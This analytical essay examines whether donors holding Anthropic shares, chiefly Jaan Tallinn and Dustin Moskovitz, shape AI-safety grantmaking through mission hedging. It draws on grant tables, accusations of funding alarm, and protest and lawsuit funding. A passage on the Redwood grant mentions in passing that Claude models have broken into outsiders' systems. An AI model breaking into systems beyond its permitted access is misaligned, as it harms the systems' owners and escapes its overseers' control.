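Her examples include a foundation that fights lung cancer and owns tobacco shares. If smoking increases, the shares rise, and the foundation has more money just when there are more smokers to help. If smoking declines, the foundation has less money but also fewer smokers to help.

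The strategy makes sense only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. Roth Tran described two ways this could happen. An advertising campaign might persuade a fixed percentage of smokers to quit, so it would help more people when more people smoke. Or the damage might accelerate, as when a species loses the last of its habitat, so preventing a little more damage becomes much more valuable.

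Hillebrandt (2018), in *A generalized strategy of mission hedging*, extended the idea to AI and other causes. He used a climate example to show that a donor can do more good with less money. In his example, a $1 million endowment invested in fossil fuels earns $10,000 if warming is mild and $60,000 if it is severe, while a diversified fund earns $50,000 either way. He assumed the two outcomes are equally likely, so the fossil-fuel shares earn $35,000 on average, 30% less than the fund. But he also assumed that $1,000 buys 10 years of healthy life if warming is mild and 100 if it is severe, so the fossil-fuel investor buys 3,050 years on average and the fund investor 2,750.

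The same reasoning applies to lab shares. Suppose AI is equally likely to move fast or slowly. A dollar spent on safety does 3 units of good if AI moves fast, because the danger is more urgent, and 1 unit if it moves slowly. Lab shares grow to 2.5 times their value if AI moves fast and fall to half if it moves slowly, while a diversified fund grows to 1.5 times its value either way.

| | AI moves fast | AI moves slowly | Average |
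|---|---|---|---|
| Good done by each dollar | 3 units | 1 unit | 2 units |
| $1 in lab shares becomes | $2.50 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Good done with the lab shares | 7.5 units | 0.5 units | 4.0 units |
| $1 in the fund becomes | $1.50 | $1.50 | $1.50 |
| Good done with the fund | 4.5 units | 1.5 units | 3.0 units |

Both investments earn the same amount on average, but the lab shares do a third more good because they pay out when money is most useful. The expected good equals the average payout times the average good per dollar, plus the covariance between the two, which measures how much they rise and fall together. The product of the averages is 1.5 × 2 = 3.0 for both investments. The covariance adds 1.0 for the lab shares and nothing for the fund.

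#### The temptation to hold back

The donor does the extra good only if she spends the money while the share price is high. Suppose she spends half of her $2.50 in the fast case and keeps the rest until it is too late to help. Her average falls to about 2.1 units, below the fund's 3.0. To match the fund, she has to spend at least 73 cents of every dollar in the fast case.

Campaigning for strict limits on the lab may be the most useful work in the fast case, doing 3 units of good per dollar. If she instead funds gentler work that does 2.2 units per dollar, the lab shares lose their advantage, even if she spends the whole $2.50.

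She will also find it hardest to spend the money this way in the fast case. Her shares have just multiplied by 2.5 and may seem likely to keep rising, so she can easily believe that waiting another year will let her do more. Mission hedging also requires donors to fund campaigns against the lab when their shares are worth the most and they have the most to lose.

Roth Tran described a version of this problem in a footnote. If a foundation's endowment pays its staff's salaries and depends heavily on a company the foundation opposes, she wrote, the staff might put less effort into fighting that company. Tallinn accepts that money can affect other people's judgement. He told Hsu that a financial interest was the most obvious reason for people who know the arguments to dismiss the dangers of AI.

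Outsiders can't tell whether a donor who holds lab shares is waiting for the right moment to fight the labs or will never fight them. A public promise made in advance might help. A donor who means to use her shares as a hedge could name the kinds of campaign she will fund and the share price at which she will start. Hillebrandt imagined groups of investors who commit to spending their profits against an industry, perhaps through contracts that pay out automatically. If other investors believed the promise, the industry's share prices might even fall.

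#### When the hedge fails

The example also makes several convenient assumptions, which the table changes one at a time. The diversified fund does 3.0 units of good on average in every row.

| Change to the example | Average good done with the lab shares |
|---|---|
| No change | 4.0 units |
| A rival lab wins in half of the fast cases, so the donor's shares multiply by only 0.5 in them | 2.5 units |
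| A dollar does 1 unit of good if AI moves fast and 3 if it moves slowly | 2.0 units |
| The donor can't sell in time if AI moves fast | 0.25 units |

Nearly all of Tallinn's wealth is in one lab, so the possibility that a rival wins is a serious problem for him. Hillebrandt advised mission hedgers to diversify across the industry they oppose. *When to diversify*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, draws a similar lesson from the collapse of FTX.

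A dollar could do less good if AI progresses so quickly that governments and researchers have too little time to use it. Hillebrandt accepted that the value of spending might rise at first as a problem got worse and then fall once it was too late, and he quoted another writer's warning that "you cannot short the apocalypse." Tallinn, by contrast, thinks his giving matters more if AI progress is fast. But he also told Hsu that much technical safety research has helped the labs build more capable systems, so some of the spending the hedge pays for may do harm.

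Tallinn has acknowledged that his policy would not work well if the most powerful AI arrived while his shares were still hard to sell. The listing reduced this problem, but it will remain until he is free to sell.

Real shares also track AI progress much less closely than the imaginary ones in the example. Michael Dickens examined this in *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* (2022), and was 70% confident in the title's conclusion for donors deciding where to put their next dollar. He found that the correlation between an American industry's revenue and its share returns averaged only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An index of chip companies tracked progress on AI tests barely more closely (0.17) than the American stock market as a whole did (0.15). He doubted that any affordable hedge would have a correlation above 0.5. In most versions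 of his model, donors did better by borrowing money to buy more of a diversified portfolio.

Dickens's results apply only loosely to Tallinn and Moskovitz. His data end in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and he modelled groups of listed companies, some of which did little AI work. The value of a company like Anthropic, which sells almost only AI, probably follows the field's progress more closely.

Dickens also pointed out that someone who buys AI shares because the market has underpriced them is seeking profit, not hedging. Underpricing explains much of Tallinn's gain. By Forbes's estimates, his investment had grown about 260-fold by the time Anthropic set its offering price. He can now give away far more whether AI speeds up or slows down. That is a strong argument for having bought the shares, but gives him no particular reason to keep them.

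The argument for hedging also depends on the donor's other goals. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association that she was not arguing against divestment in general and that her strategy was meant for foundations fighting a specific activity. The strategy therefore suits Tallinn, who gives mainly to AI safety, better than Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who also fund several unrelated causes.

#### Buying shares and keeping them

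Roth Tran assumes in her basic model that a foundation doesn't lead a company to do more harm by buying its shares. This is reasonable for most shares bought on a stock market, where the buyer pays the previous owner, not the company. But she allows that a purchase might increase harm if it looked like an endorsement, or if it pushed up the share price and made it cheaper for the company to raise money.

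Hillebrandt warned that the strategy can backfire outside such markets. If a donor gives a start-up seed money to develop a harmful tobacco product that nobody else would have funded, the donor has caused the harm. Anthropic's early rounds were closer to this case than to a stock-market purchase, because the company was new, few investors were interested, and their money directly funded building AI.

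Since the listing, keeping shares in Anthropic gives the company no new money, and selling them usually just transfers them to another investor. Mission hedging may therefore justify keeping the shares now, even if it could not have justified buying them in 2021. Donors have to rely on displacement to justify the original purchase.

### If every worried investor reasons alike

Each early investor could say that Anthropic would have found the money elsewhere. But if several worried investors reason this way, each may be counting on the others, and together they fund the lab. Tallinn has called this a fair criticism under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also deciding for everyone who reasons as they do.

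Roth Tran considered a similar objection, using the philosopher William Irvine's test of whether an action would cause problems if everyone repeated it. She thought mission hedging would probably pass, because all the foundations opposed to a particular industry would together own only a small part of it. In one model she cited, environmentally minded investors had to account for at least 20% of the investment in a polluting company before their decisions made it clean up.

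Anthropic's early funding does much worse on this test. Tallinn and FTX, whose founder was also an AI safety donor, supplied roughly 80% of the $704 million raised in Anthropic's first two rounds, not counting the money from Moskovitz and Macroscopic Ventures. A model of listed polluters is only a loose guide to a start-up, but 80% is clearly a large enough share to matter.

Tallinn answers that venture capitalists would have replaced the whole group. If so, Anthropic would have lost its sympathetic investors but not its funding after a joint refusal. Otherwise, a joint refusal might have left the company smaller or delayed it. The displacement argument depends on the same guess about what venture capitalists would have done in 2021.

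Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic. Tallinn at first took this as an example of functional decision theory, but Dai said it was not. He suspects that hardly anyone's choices are linked in the way the theory requires, because people differ so much in their ethics, attitudes to risk and opinions about AI. He refused mainly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans or take part in work he thought increased the danger. He also did not want investing to bias his thinking and public comments in the company's favour.

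The objection applies to Tallinn even under an ordinary theory of choice, because he led the first round and other investors often take confidence from a well-known lead investor. If he had refused and explained why in public, some of the others might have refused too.

Tallinn agreed that an investment can look like an endorsement. He said this had made him hesitate at the time, and that he had discussed it with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known people warning about AI. In the online discussion, another participant suggested that investors should publish their concerns about a start-up before investing, so that engineers thinking of working there would know what to watch for and the investor would find it easier to criticise the company later.

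Owning shares in Anthropic has not stopped Tallinn from criticizing it publicly. In 2023 he said that it was handling something dangerous and that perhaps nobody should be doing so, though he added that it was far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. He may well have been right about that, but the claim would have been easier to believe from someone like Dai, who had turned down the chance to own the shares.

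## What donors with lab shares have funded

In 2026, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz together promised about $1.5 million to PauseAI Global, part of a movement that stages protests outside frontier labs. Both men had invested in Anthropic in 2021, so owning lab shares does not always stop donors from funding protests. Donors with shares may still give less to protests than they would without them, or avoid campaigns that single out the lab they partly own.

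### What would count as evidence

Researchers can make only rough comparisons between donors who own lab shares and donors who don't. In an ideal experiment, they would count the campaigns funded by each of two donors who agreed about everything to do with AI, only one of whom owned shares.

Nearly every large funder of AI safety has some tie to a lab, which makes it hard to compare donors who own lab shares with donors who don't. Even the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns openly against the race to build more powerful AI, has such a tie. Tallinn co-founded it, and he says it too invests in AI to pay for safety work.

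Researchers can also track one donor's giving over time. Tallinn and Moskovitz had already owned Anthropic shares for two years when PauseAI started in 2023, so there is hardly any record of how they treated such groups before they invested. But their stakes were worth far more in 2026 than in 2023. If owning shares discourages donors from funding campaigns, the proportion of their giving that goes to campaigns should have fallen as their shares gained value.

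A donor who simply dislikes protest should dislike it whether the target is the lab they own shares in or a rival, so comparing their support for the two kinds of campaign is more revealing. But their support may also differ because one lab has done more than the other to deserve a campaign.

### Grants through SFF

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes a list of the grants it has recommended to its donors. For late 2023, Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) also lists the money Tallinn gave through Lightspeed Grants, a programme that ran alongside SFF's own. The table shows the listed grants, in thousands of dollars, to groups that protest, sue, lobby for limits the labs oppose, or criticise labs in public.

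| Group | Tallinn, late 2023 | Tallinn, 2024 | Tallinn, 2025 | Tallinn, 2026 | Moskovitz, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI (global and German groups) | 20 | – | – | 1,055 | 480 |
| Holly Elmore's campaign, PauseAI US | 89 | – | – | – | – |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | – | 278 | 150 | 459 | 553 |
| Legal Safety Lab | – | 29 | 101 | 771 | – |
| The Midas Project | – | 31 | – | – | – |
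| Encode | – | 50 | 516 | – | – |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | – | 54 | 1,607 | – | – |
| Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its Action Fund | 1,329 | 5,067 | 1,061 | 492 | – |
| StopAI | – | – | – | – | – |
| ControlAI | – | – | – | – | – |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | – | – |

A dash means only that the lists show no grant. The group may never have applied, or it may have received money that the lists leave out. In *AMA PauseAI US needs money* (Elmore, 2024), the head of PauseAI US wrote that the group had received several speculation grants, which are paid before an SFF round. SFF's list for that year has no entry for the group.

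The amounts also include matching pledges, which donors pay only if others also give. MIRI's award for 2025 was almost entirely a matching pledge. Nearly all the grants are for general support, so nobody can trace a particular dollar to a picket or a lawsuit. CAIS, the largest recipient in the table, spends much of its money on research.

#### Did the money shrink as the shares rose?

Protest and legal groups received about 2.9% of the money that evaluators recommended in late 2023, including $404,200 for an AI litigation project and $30,000 for a campaign for a moratorium on advanced AI. Their share was 1.6% in 2024, 0.7% in 2025 and 5.3% in 2026. Anthropic's valuation rose about fivefold between September 2025 and May 2026. If the donors had become more protective of the company as their stakes grew, the share should have been lowest in 2026, but it was highest that year.

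However, a few decisions can change these percentages a lot. Without the grant to PauseAI Global, the 2026 figure would be 2.9%. Adding Encode, MIRI and the Midas Project, which do not mainly protest or sue, gives 2.3% in 2024, 6.9% in 2025 and 5.3% in 2026. Either way, the percentage for campaigners was higher in 2026 than in 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of shareholding. The increase fits better with mission hedging, in which a donor spends more against the labs as the donor's shares in them rise in value.

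In the 2026 round, Tallinn gave about 6.7% of his donations to protest and legal groups, and Moskovitz gave about 3.6% of his. Tallinn gave the larger share even though he had more to lose, with nearly all his wealth in Anthropic.

But most of Moskovitz's giving goes through Coefficient Giving. His $1.03 million for these groups is about 0.1% of the roughly $1 billion that Good Ventures expected to spend on AI in 2026. PauseAI Global may also have received his money partly by accident. SFF named Tallinn as the round's funder in its call for applications and did not mention Moskovitz, so a group too nervous to approach Coefficient could have applied to SFF without knowing that Moskovitz would see the results.

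#### Who chose the grants

Evaluators recommend the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, so Tallinn's record partly reflects their opinions. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) breaks down each award by the panel that recommended it. A panel of three, called the Freedom Track, recommended 97% of the money for MIRI, Encode and SaferAI, a group that rates labs' safety practices. The main panel of six recommended only $46,000 for MIRI and $12,000 for Encode. With one or two different people on the small panel, Tallinn's record for 2025 might have shown much less support for critics of the labs.

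Tallinn still had a large say, because he decided how far to defer to each evaluator and could adjust the final amounts. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct between $2 million and $4 million, but it directed about $14 million. The main panel included Nate Soares and Malo Bourgon, who run MIRI and think nobody should be building the kind of systems Anthropic builds. An investor trying to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to take their advice.

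Tallinn's record looks different among grants that nobody could apply for. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee* describes a group of Tallinn, two SFF advisers and a few anonymous voters, who look for projects themselves. In 2024 they gave about $16.6 million. The largest gift was $4 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Other gifts funded policy groups, a film-related project and work on chips with built-in controls. CAIS and its Action Fund received $2.3 million, but the list includes no protest groups and no groups that mainly sue labs.

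There were no applicants, so self-censorship by applicants can't explain this gap. Shareholders avoiding hostile campaigns when they choose grantees themselves could explain it, but a preference for research and policy could explain it equally well. Tallinn's committee also had little reason to seek out groups that could simply apply to SFF.

### Refusals, and what grantees say

The next table compares the donors, including the Future of Life Institute, the closest of them to an outsider. A dash means the answer is unknown.

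| Donor | Lab shares | Protest and legal groups funded | Refusals reported | General reasons for refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | about 1.15% of Anthropic (estimate) | PauseAI, two legal groups, several smaller campaigns | PauseAI US, 2024 | SFF's company avoids work that would inflame public debate |
| Moskovitz, through SFF | up to 0.8%, now in a nonprofit (estimate) | PauseAI Global, LASST | – | as above |
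| Good Ventures, advised by Coefficient | probably holds Moskovitz's shares | – | PauseAI US, according to Elmore | expects to refuse many good proposals |
| Future of Life Institute | unclear | PauseAI US, $200,000 in 2026 | – | – |

The best-documented refusal is SFF's rejection of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an international treaty to pause frontier AI development. Elmore wrote in November 2024 that she was surprised to receive nothing in SFF's main round, and that her group had only enough money to last until the end of the year. She did not say why the evaluators had turned it down.

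SFF's rules let donors make grants that the evaluators did not endorse, so Tallinn could have overruled them, as he had before. In 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for the MIT research group of Max Tegmark, who leads the Future of Life Institute, and SFF reported that Tallinn had given the group $1 million on his own authority. He does not seem to have made a similar grant to PauseAI US.

Lab shares don't clearly explain why Tallinn would fund PauseAI Global and not PauseAI US, since a pause would cost him the same whichever group won it. One possible reason is that an American group can put more pressure on Anthropic and on the government that regulates it. Other differences, such as each group's plans and the evaluators' views of its leaders, seem at least as likely to explain the choice. Future of Life Institute's *PauseAI US* (2026) records a $200,000 grant to the American group,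 less than a fifth of what Tallinn alone promised to the other PauseAI groups that year.

Less is known about what Coefficient refuses. *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a grants database under Coefficient's old name, Open Philanthropy, includes research on complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin and work on export controls for AI chips. A list of grants doesn't show which campaigns applied or which ones Coefficient rejected. Elmore claims that Coefficient refuses to fund her group for Anthropic's sake, but no published document confirms that motive.

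No grantee or grantmaker appears to have said publicly that they softened criticism of Anthropic to please a donor. The closest thing is a complaint about dependence, reported in *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), from the newsletter Inside the Black Box. After Coefficient declined his request for $1 million, the founder of Coordinal Research, an AI safety platform, wrote that the field had "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them", and that this pressure produced too little of the work he thought most necessary. He was describing the concentration of funding, which would be a problem even if Moskovitz had never bought shares in a lab.

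The lack of testimony is only weak evidence that nothing happened. Someone who said they had toned down a report to keep a grant would be admitting a serious fault and risking the grant. People the funders have already refused, like Elmore, are the freest to talk, but they often can't know why they were refused.

### Anthropic compared with its rivals

If owning lab shares leads donors to protect Anthropic in particular, we would expect them to support more hostile work against OpenAI and Google DeepMind than against Anthropic. Some of the evidence fits this prediction. The Midas Project, which Tallinn gave a small grant in 2024, later helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, and PauseAI's best-known early demonstration was outside Google DeepMind. But by late 2026, groups that Tallinn had funded were attacking Anthropic too.

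#### The Redwood grant

Coefficient, a fund with ties to Anthropic, gave $36 million to Redwood Research, which later examined the Hugging Face break-in for OpenAI. The grant does not show that Coefficient set out to fund scrutiny of a rival, because it came eight months before the break-in, when Coefficient could not have known that OpenAI would ask for help. Redwood's work on OpenAI also shows little about how it would treat Anthropic, because it has not yet had to judge both labs in similar circumstances. A harsh Redwood report on Anthropic, whose Claude models have also broken into outsiders' systems, would allow a fairer comparison.

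Redwood depends heavily on large grants. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports from tax filings that the group's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million and drew partly on its savings. At that rate of spending, the Coefficient grant would pay for about twelve years of work. The grant's size also shows Coefficient's priorities, since this one award to a research group exceeded the total SFF recommended in 2025.

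Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add around $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), a reporter for The Next Web argued that independent scrutiny of the labs was therefore becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." That reasonably described the new money, but it did not fit the Redwood grant very well, because Coefficient's largest donor made his first fortune at Facebook.

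#### SaferAI's ratings

SaferAI scores twelve companies on 65 criteria it adapted from risk management in aviation and nuclear power. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it has consistently ranked Anthropic first but has downgraded it three times. The article's figures show only two of these downgrades, from 2.2 out of 5 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* also reports that Tallinn is SaferAI's main funder, that an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board and comments on the ratings method, and that SaferAI publishes no conflict-of-interest policy.

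The article is not entirely reliable. It gives Coefficient's total giving across all causes since 2011 as about $336 million, but the true figure is around $7 billion. SFF's lists confirm that Tallinn has supported SaferAI, with $95,000 in 2024 and up to $311,000 in 2025, including a $111,000 matching pledge. The lists don't show SaferAI's other funding, so they can't confirm that he was its main funder.

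The downgrades embarrassed a lab that Tallinn partly owns, so they are good evidence that his funding doesn't stop grantees from criticising it, but they don't rule out a milder influence. Without the Anthropic adviser, the scores might have been lower still, or Anthropic might not have come first. The 2026 list has no grant for SaferAI, which a sceptic might see as a penalty, but it also omits several other groups that received money in 2025, including some that had never downgraded Anthropic.

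#### CAIS and Anthropic's other critics

CAIS is a better test. It published its "MisAnthropic" statement, one of the harshest attacks on Anthropic, the day before the company's listing. Tallinn held nearly all his wealth in Anthropic and had promised CAIS and its Action Fund about $7.9 million since mid-2023. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, Open Philanthropy had supplied nearly half of CAIS's operating revenue between 2022 and 2023. Both of Anthropic's best-known donor-shareholders had therefore helped to build CAIS.

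The two donors may not have known the attack was coming, and SFF had settled its 2026 grants before the statement appeared. If CAIS applies again and the donors sharply reduce their support without a convincing reason, the theory that they punish criticism of Anthropic will look stronger. If they keep funding CAIS at the same level, that theory will be hard to defend.

Other beneficiaries of Tallinn's giving have criticised Anthropic in detail. Nathan Calvin, who was general counsel of Encode in 2025, published a list of nine complaints in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces it. Calvin objected, among other things, that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause if it could not show its models were safe enough, and that its draft federal bill would override state AI laws. Dario Amodei replied at length, accepting that Anthropic had made some mistakes but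 defending its strategy. He also said something would be wrong if nobody harshly criticised a company of its size.

Mowshowitz called Anthropic "a frustrating company" and judged its safety culture relatively strong but inadequate. He was on the Freedom Track panel in 2024 and 2025, and in 2024 Tallinn's committee gave him $200,000 with no conditions. These people do criticize Anthropic, though they may still hold back in ways nobody can see.

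#### What the donors say about their own lab

Tallinn signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a pause, and its 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it. Both measures would restrain Anthropic along with every other AI developer. The ban would probably cost Tallinn more money than it would cost almost any other signatory.

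Moskovitz was quieter for longer, but on the day of the listing The New York Times published a statement from him, which Jacobine quotes in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners* (2026). He said he and Cari Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The newspaper also reported that he had been a board observer at Anthropic, and that his spokesman would not name the nonprofit that now holds the shares.

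These statements matter somewhat because they make it awkward for either man to defend Anthropic's pace later. But signing a letter is a much smaller commitment than paying for a lawsuit, and a statement aimed at all the labs does less harm to Anthropic than one aimed at Anthropic alone. Grants are better evidence, and the SFF lists show that Tallinn has acted on his words more than Moskovitz has.

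### The protest outside Anthropic

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters. Nolan reported that they wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful ones without human help. The speakers included Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety concerns.

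It is not clear who organised or paid for the protest. PauseAI Global had just received a large grant, but that doesn't connect Tallinn or Moskovitz to this event, and PauseAI US is a separate organisation. If either man's money helped pay for it, he funded a picket of a lab he owns shares in, on a day when the lab was worth more than ever before.

The protest may not have needed a big donor. A hundred volunteers with signs and a loudspeaker can hold a demonstration for a few thousand dollars. Campaigners need large grants mainly to employ staff, run advertisements for months or take a company to court. A donor's refusal therefore harms lawsuits and sustained lobbying more than it harms street protests, so a lively protest movement is poor evidence that campaigners have enough money.

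Others besides the protesters also broke with the company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety standards, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers he knew considered it the lab most likely to cause a catastrophe.

### Other reasons for funding few campaigns

Even in 2026, protest and legal groups received only about 5% of SFF's money, and perhaps a much smaller part of Coefficient's. Donors could have several reasons for this besides their shares in the labs.

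Tallinn and Open Philanthropy both seem to prefer funding research and policy. They were funding technical work before PauseAI existed, so this preference is at least partly older than the protest movement. It explains why Redwood received $36 million and why Tallinn's committee chose no protest groups. But it doesn't rule out that the shares influenced the grants, because a donor who believes that careful labs and good research can make AI safe is also more likely to have invested in a lab such as Anthropic, and that belief could have led to both the shareholding and the grants.

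Donors may also doubt that protest works. It is hard to show that a picket changed a lab's behaviour, and a bad one could make safety advocates look extreme. SFF's company worries about inflaming public debate, but SFF still recommended $1.5 million for PauseAI Global, so it evidently doesn't think all protest is harmful. If doubts about protest were the whole explanation, donors should still be willing to fund other hostile work. Moskovitz's $553,000 for LASST, which pursues litigation, is a small sign that he is willing to do so.

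The law can explain only some refusals to fund campaigns against the labs. An American private foundation generally can't earmark a grant for lobbying, and neither foundations nor charities may support political candidates. Grants to foreign groups, such as the Dutch foundation that receives PauseAI Global's money, also require extra checks. But a charity may hold a lawful demonstration or sue a company, and a foundation may pay that charity's general costs. Legal caution could explain a refusal to fund StopAI, whose members have blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, but not a refusal to fund an orderly picket.

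FTX's collapse plausibly made donors cautious for a while. The scandal damaged effective altruism's reputation, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* estimates that it removed about $32 million a year in AI safety grants, so the remaining donors had good reason to avoid controversy and fund established work. But Tallinn funded moratorium campaigns within about a year of the collapse. By 2026 Coefficient was spending several times as much on AI as in 2024, so a shortage of money no longer explains why campaigners receive so little of it.

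Donors may simply have agreed with Anthropic's strategy. That would once have been a strong explanation for Moskovitz, who helped start the company because he wanted a safer lab. It has become weaker since he said publicly that Anthropic is moving too fast. If in 2027 Good Ventures still funds no pressure on Anthropic to slow down, its defenders will need to explain why his stated view has not affected his foundation's grants.

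### Predictions that can be checked by 2031

A March 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that donors from Anthropic would favour groups whose work is compatible with the company's plans, even if no donor intended this. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* later summarised the argument. The essay also made several predictions for the next five years as rough indications of who was right.

The author expected money from Anthropic shares to supply more than 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits. It is too early to judge this forecast, because many employees can't yet sell or give away most of their shares. The result will also depend on which donations are counted as Anthropic money. On Manifund's figures for 2026, Macroscopic and Tallinn's part of SFF together provide about 7% of the total. Including everything from Good Ventures would put the figure above half. Good Ventures probably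 holds some Anthropic shares, but most of its wealth comes from elsewhere.

Another prediction was that funding for groups that call for binding limits on labs would grow more slowly than funding for the field as a whole. So far, the opposite has happened within SFF. Its total recommendations roughly tripled between 2024 and 2026, while the amount for protest and legal groups grew about tenfold, from a very low base. Coefficient is many times larger than SFF, so the prediction could still prove correct for the whole field if Coefficient's new money goes mostly to research.

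The author also predicted that METR's budget would grow more slowly than those of evaluators closer to Anthropic, unless METR found substantial government or other non-industry money. Tallinn's support for METR rose from $204,000 in 2024 to as much as $2.2 million in 2026. However, the essay did not name the evaluators to compare METR with, and METR might do well or badly for unrelated reasons.

The author would concede the argument if, by 2031, more than half of the field's money came from outside the AI industry and the groups it funded had produced findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic. Moskovitz's Facebook fortune may already satisfy the funding condition, depending on how his Anthropic shares are counted. Binding limits are much harder to achieve and depend on governments at least as much as on donors.

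## The charge that lab shareholders pay for alarm about AI

Some people in the AI industry and in American politics think that donors with lab shares fund too many warnings about AI. They argue that fear helps Anthropic because it makes the company's products seem powerful and encourages rules that competitors will find harder to meet. They say this gives donors who own shares in the company a reason to pay for alarm.

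### Accusations in 2025

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made a well-known early version of the accusation in October 2025. After Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay saying he was both optimistic about AI and deeply afraid of it, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." Regulatory capture happens when a company gets rules written or enforced for its own benefit instead of the public's. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI laws that he said was hurting start-ups.

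Dario Amodei publicly pointed out a week later that SB 53, a California law on AI safety reporting that Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. That is a good answer to the complaint about start-ups, but it doesn't rule out an advantage for Anthropic over large rivals. Sacks was attacking Anthropic's own lobbying, and he offered no evidence about donors in his post.

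OpenAI targeted its critics' funders directly. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a rival lab, was suing to stop it from restructuring as a more conventional company. In 2025 OpenAI's lawyers used that case to subpoena documents from nonprofits that had criticised the restructuring. NBC News counted at least seven subpoenaed groups, including Encode, the Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, all of which Jaan Tallinn has funded, and the Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded.

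Nathan Calvin of Encode said that a sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home at dinner time. In it, OpenAI asked about Musk, but also demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said OpenAI had in effect asked him to list every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had supported Musk's side in court and that OpenAI had good reason to ask who was paying for it.

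Both groups denied that Musk funded them, and Calvin said he had handed over no documents. Johnston later said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the subpoena. It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about funding, since a competitor could well pay for criticism. But its demands went far beyond funding, and they harmed the Midas Project whether or not Musk had funded it.

### Kevin Bass's accusation

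On 12 September 2026 Amodei proposed that labs admit embedded evaluators, who are outside reviewers with nearly the same access as employees. Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) reports that he suggested METR for this work. Two days later the Substack writer Kevin Bass, posting on X as kevinnbass (2026), called for Congress to investigate what he called the "Anthropic Network". Protos reported that the post drew nearly 5 million views and said it had not checked Bass's claims.

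Bass argued that Dustin Moskovitz had put Anthropic shares into Good Ventures, whose money supports both METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that pays for reporting on AI. In Bass's account, Tarbell's reporting frightens the public, METR offers the remedy, and both help Anthropic grow. The shares then rise, and the foundation can give more to both groups. He described these as structural incentives, so his argument, like the argument that owning shares softens campaigns against the labs, doesn't depend on anyone lying.

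Other writers soon made similar accusations. Crozier (2026) published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* in the Washington Examiner three days after Bass. After Anthropic's listing, Wilcox (2026) argued in a Blaze Media opinion column that a network of overlapping donors was shaping the debate over AI policy.

The table gives a verdict on each link in Bass's chain.

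| Link | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz gave his Anthropic shares to a nonprofit | Documented | He confirmed it |
| The nonprofit is Good Ventures | Inferred | He said "our foundation", and his spokesman would not name it |
| The shares were most of its portfolio | Unsupported | Probably under half when Bass wrote |
| Good Ventures pays for much of AI safety | Documented | About half of the field's funding in 2026 |
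| Good Ventures is a main funder of METR | Unsupported | METR's list of supporters does not name it |
| Coefficient Giving funds Tarbell | Documented | It supplied most of Tarbell's money as of 2025 |
| METR and Tarbell slant their work to help Anthropic | Unsupported | No known instruction, and some evidence against |
| Alarm raises the value of Anthropic's shares | Unknown | It depends on what the alarm leads to |

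#### Anthropic's share of the foundation

Bass valued Moskovitz's stake at more than $7.7 billion, which is 0.8% of Anthropic at its May 2026 valuation. Good Ventures' latest available tax filing reported $10.1 billion in assets. The first figure is 76% of the second, which would support Bass's claim that the shares are most of the portfolio.

But the two figures come from different dates. The filing probably covers 2024, before Moskovitz and Cari Tuna gave the shares away, so the shares have to be added to the $10.1 billion, which makes them $7.7 billion of $17.8 billion, or 43%. The filing doesn't name Anthropic, so it doesn't show whether the shares were already included. If they were, at $500 million, the result is 45%. Both percentages use Forbes's highest estimate of the stake and assume that the foundation's other investments have kept their value.

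Bass may still be roughly right about the size of the stake. He dated the $500 million valuation to early 2025, whereas Protos dated it to November of that year. In March 2025 investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, so $500 million was then about 0.8% of the company. That matches Forbes's later maximum, which suggests that the true figure is near the top of Forbes's range. By the listing in November 2026, the shares could have grown to slightly more than half of the foundation's assets.

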